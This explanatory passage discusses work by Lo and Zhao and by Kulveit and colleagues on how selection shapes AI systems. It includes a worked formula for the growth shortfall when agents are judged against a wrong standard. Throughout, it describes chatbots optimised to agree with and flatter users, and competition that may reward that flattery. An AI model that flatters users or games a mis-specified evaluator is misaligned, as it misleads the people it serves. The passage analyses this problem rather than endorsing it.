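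The other part of the comparison that holds is that a trait can attract others without benefiting them. An orchid can attract bees without feeding them, and a chatbot can attract users without helping them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses the related problem of AI agents that search for improvements but judge them by the wrong standard.

In their model, each member of a population chooses one of two actions, and only one works in the current conditions. If the first action works with probability p, and a fraction f of the population chooses it, the population's average growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, falls short of the best possible by

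p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

In an invented example, agreeing with the user and correcting the user are each the right choice half the time, but the agents' evaluator treats 80% agreement as ideal. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.8, the shortfall is 0.223, so the population typically grows only 80% as much per generation as it could. Letting the agents test more variants gets them to 80% agreement sooner and improves their measured performance, but the shortfall remains.

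Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such an error, perhaps slowly, because growth in their model depends on what works. A chatbot company, however, grows by offering what users will pay for, so if users prefer a chatbot that agrees too often, competition for customers may reinforce the error.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that cultures that seriously harmed their own communities tended to disappear with them. This limit on harmful customs and ideas weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas without people, because an idea could then keep spreading however much it harmed people.

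In a second paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao model populations of AI systems that depend on human support. They find that selection can favour systems that help people, even when helping reduces the systems' immediate reproduction. This requires people to direct their support to the systems that help them, and the systems to keep needing that support. If people support a chatbot that flatters them as much as one that helps them, the helpful one loses its advantage.
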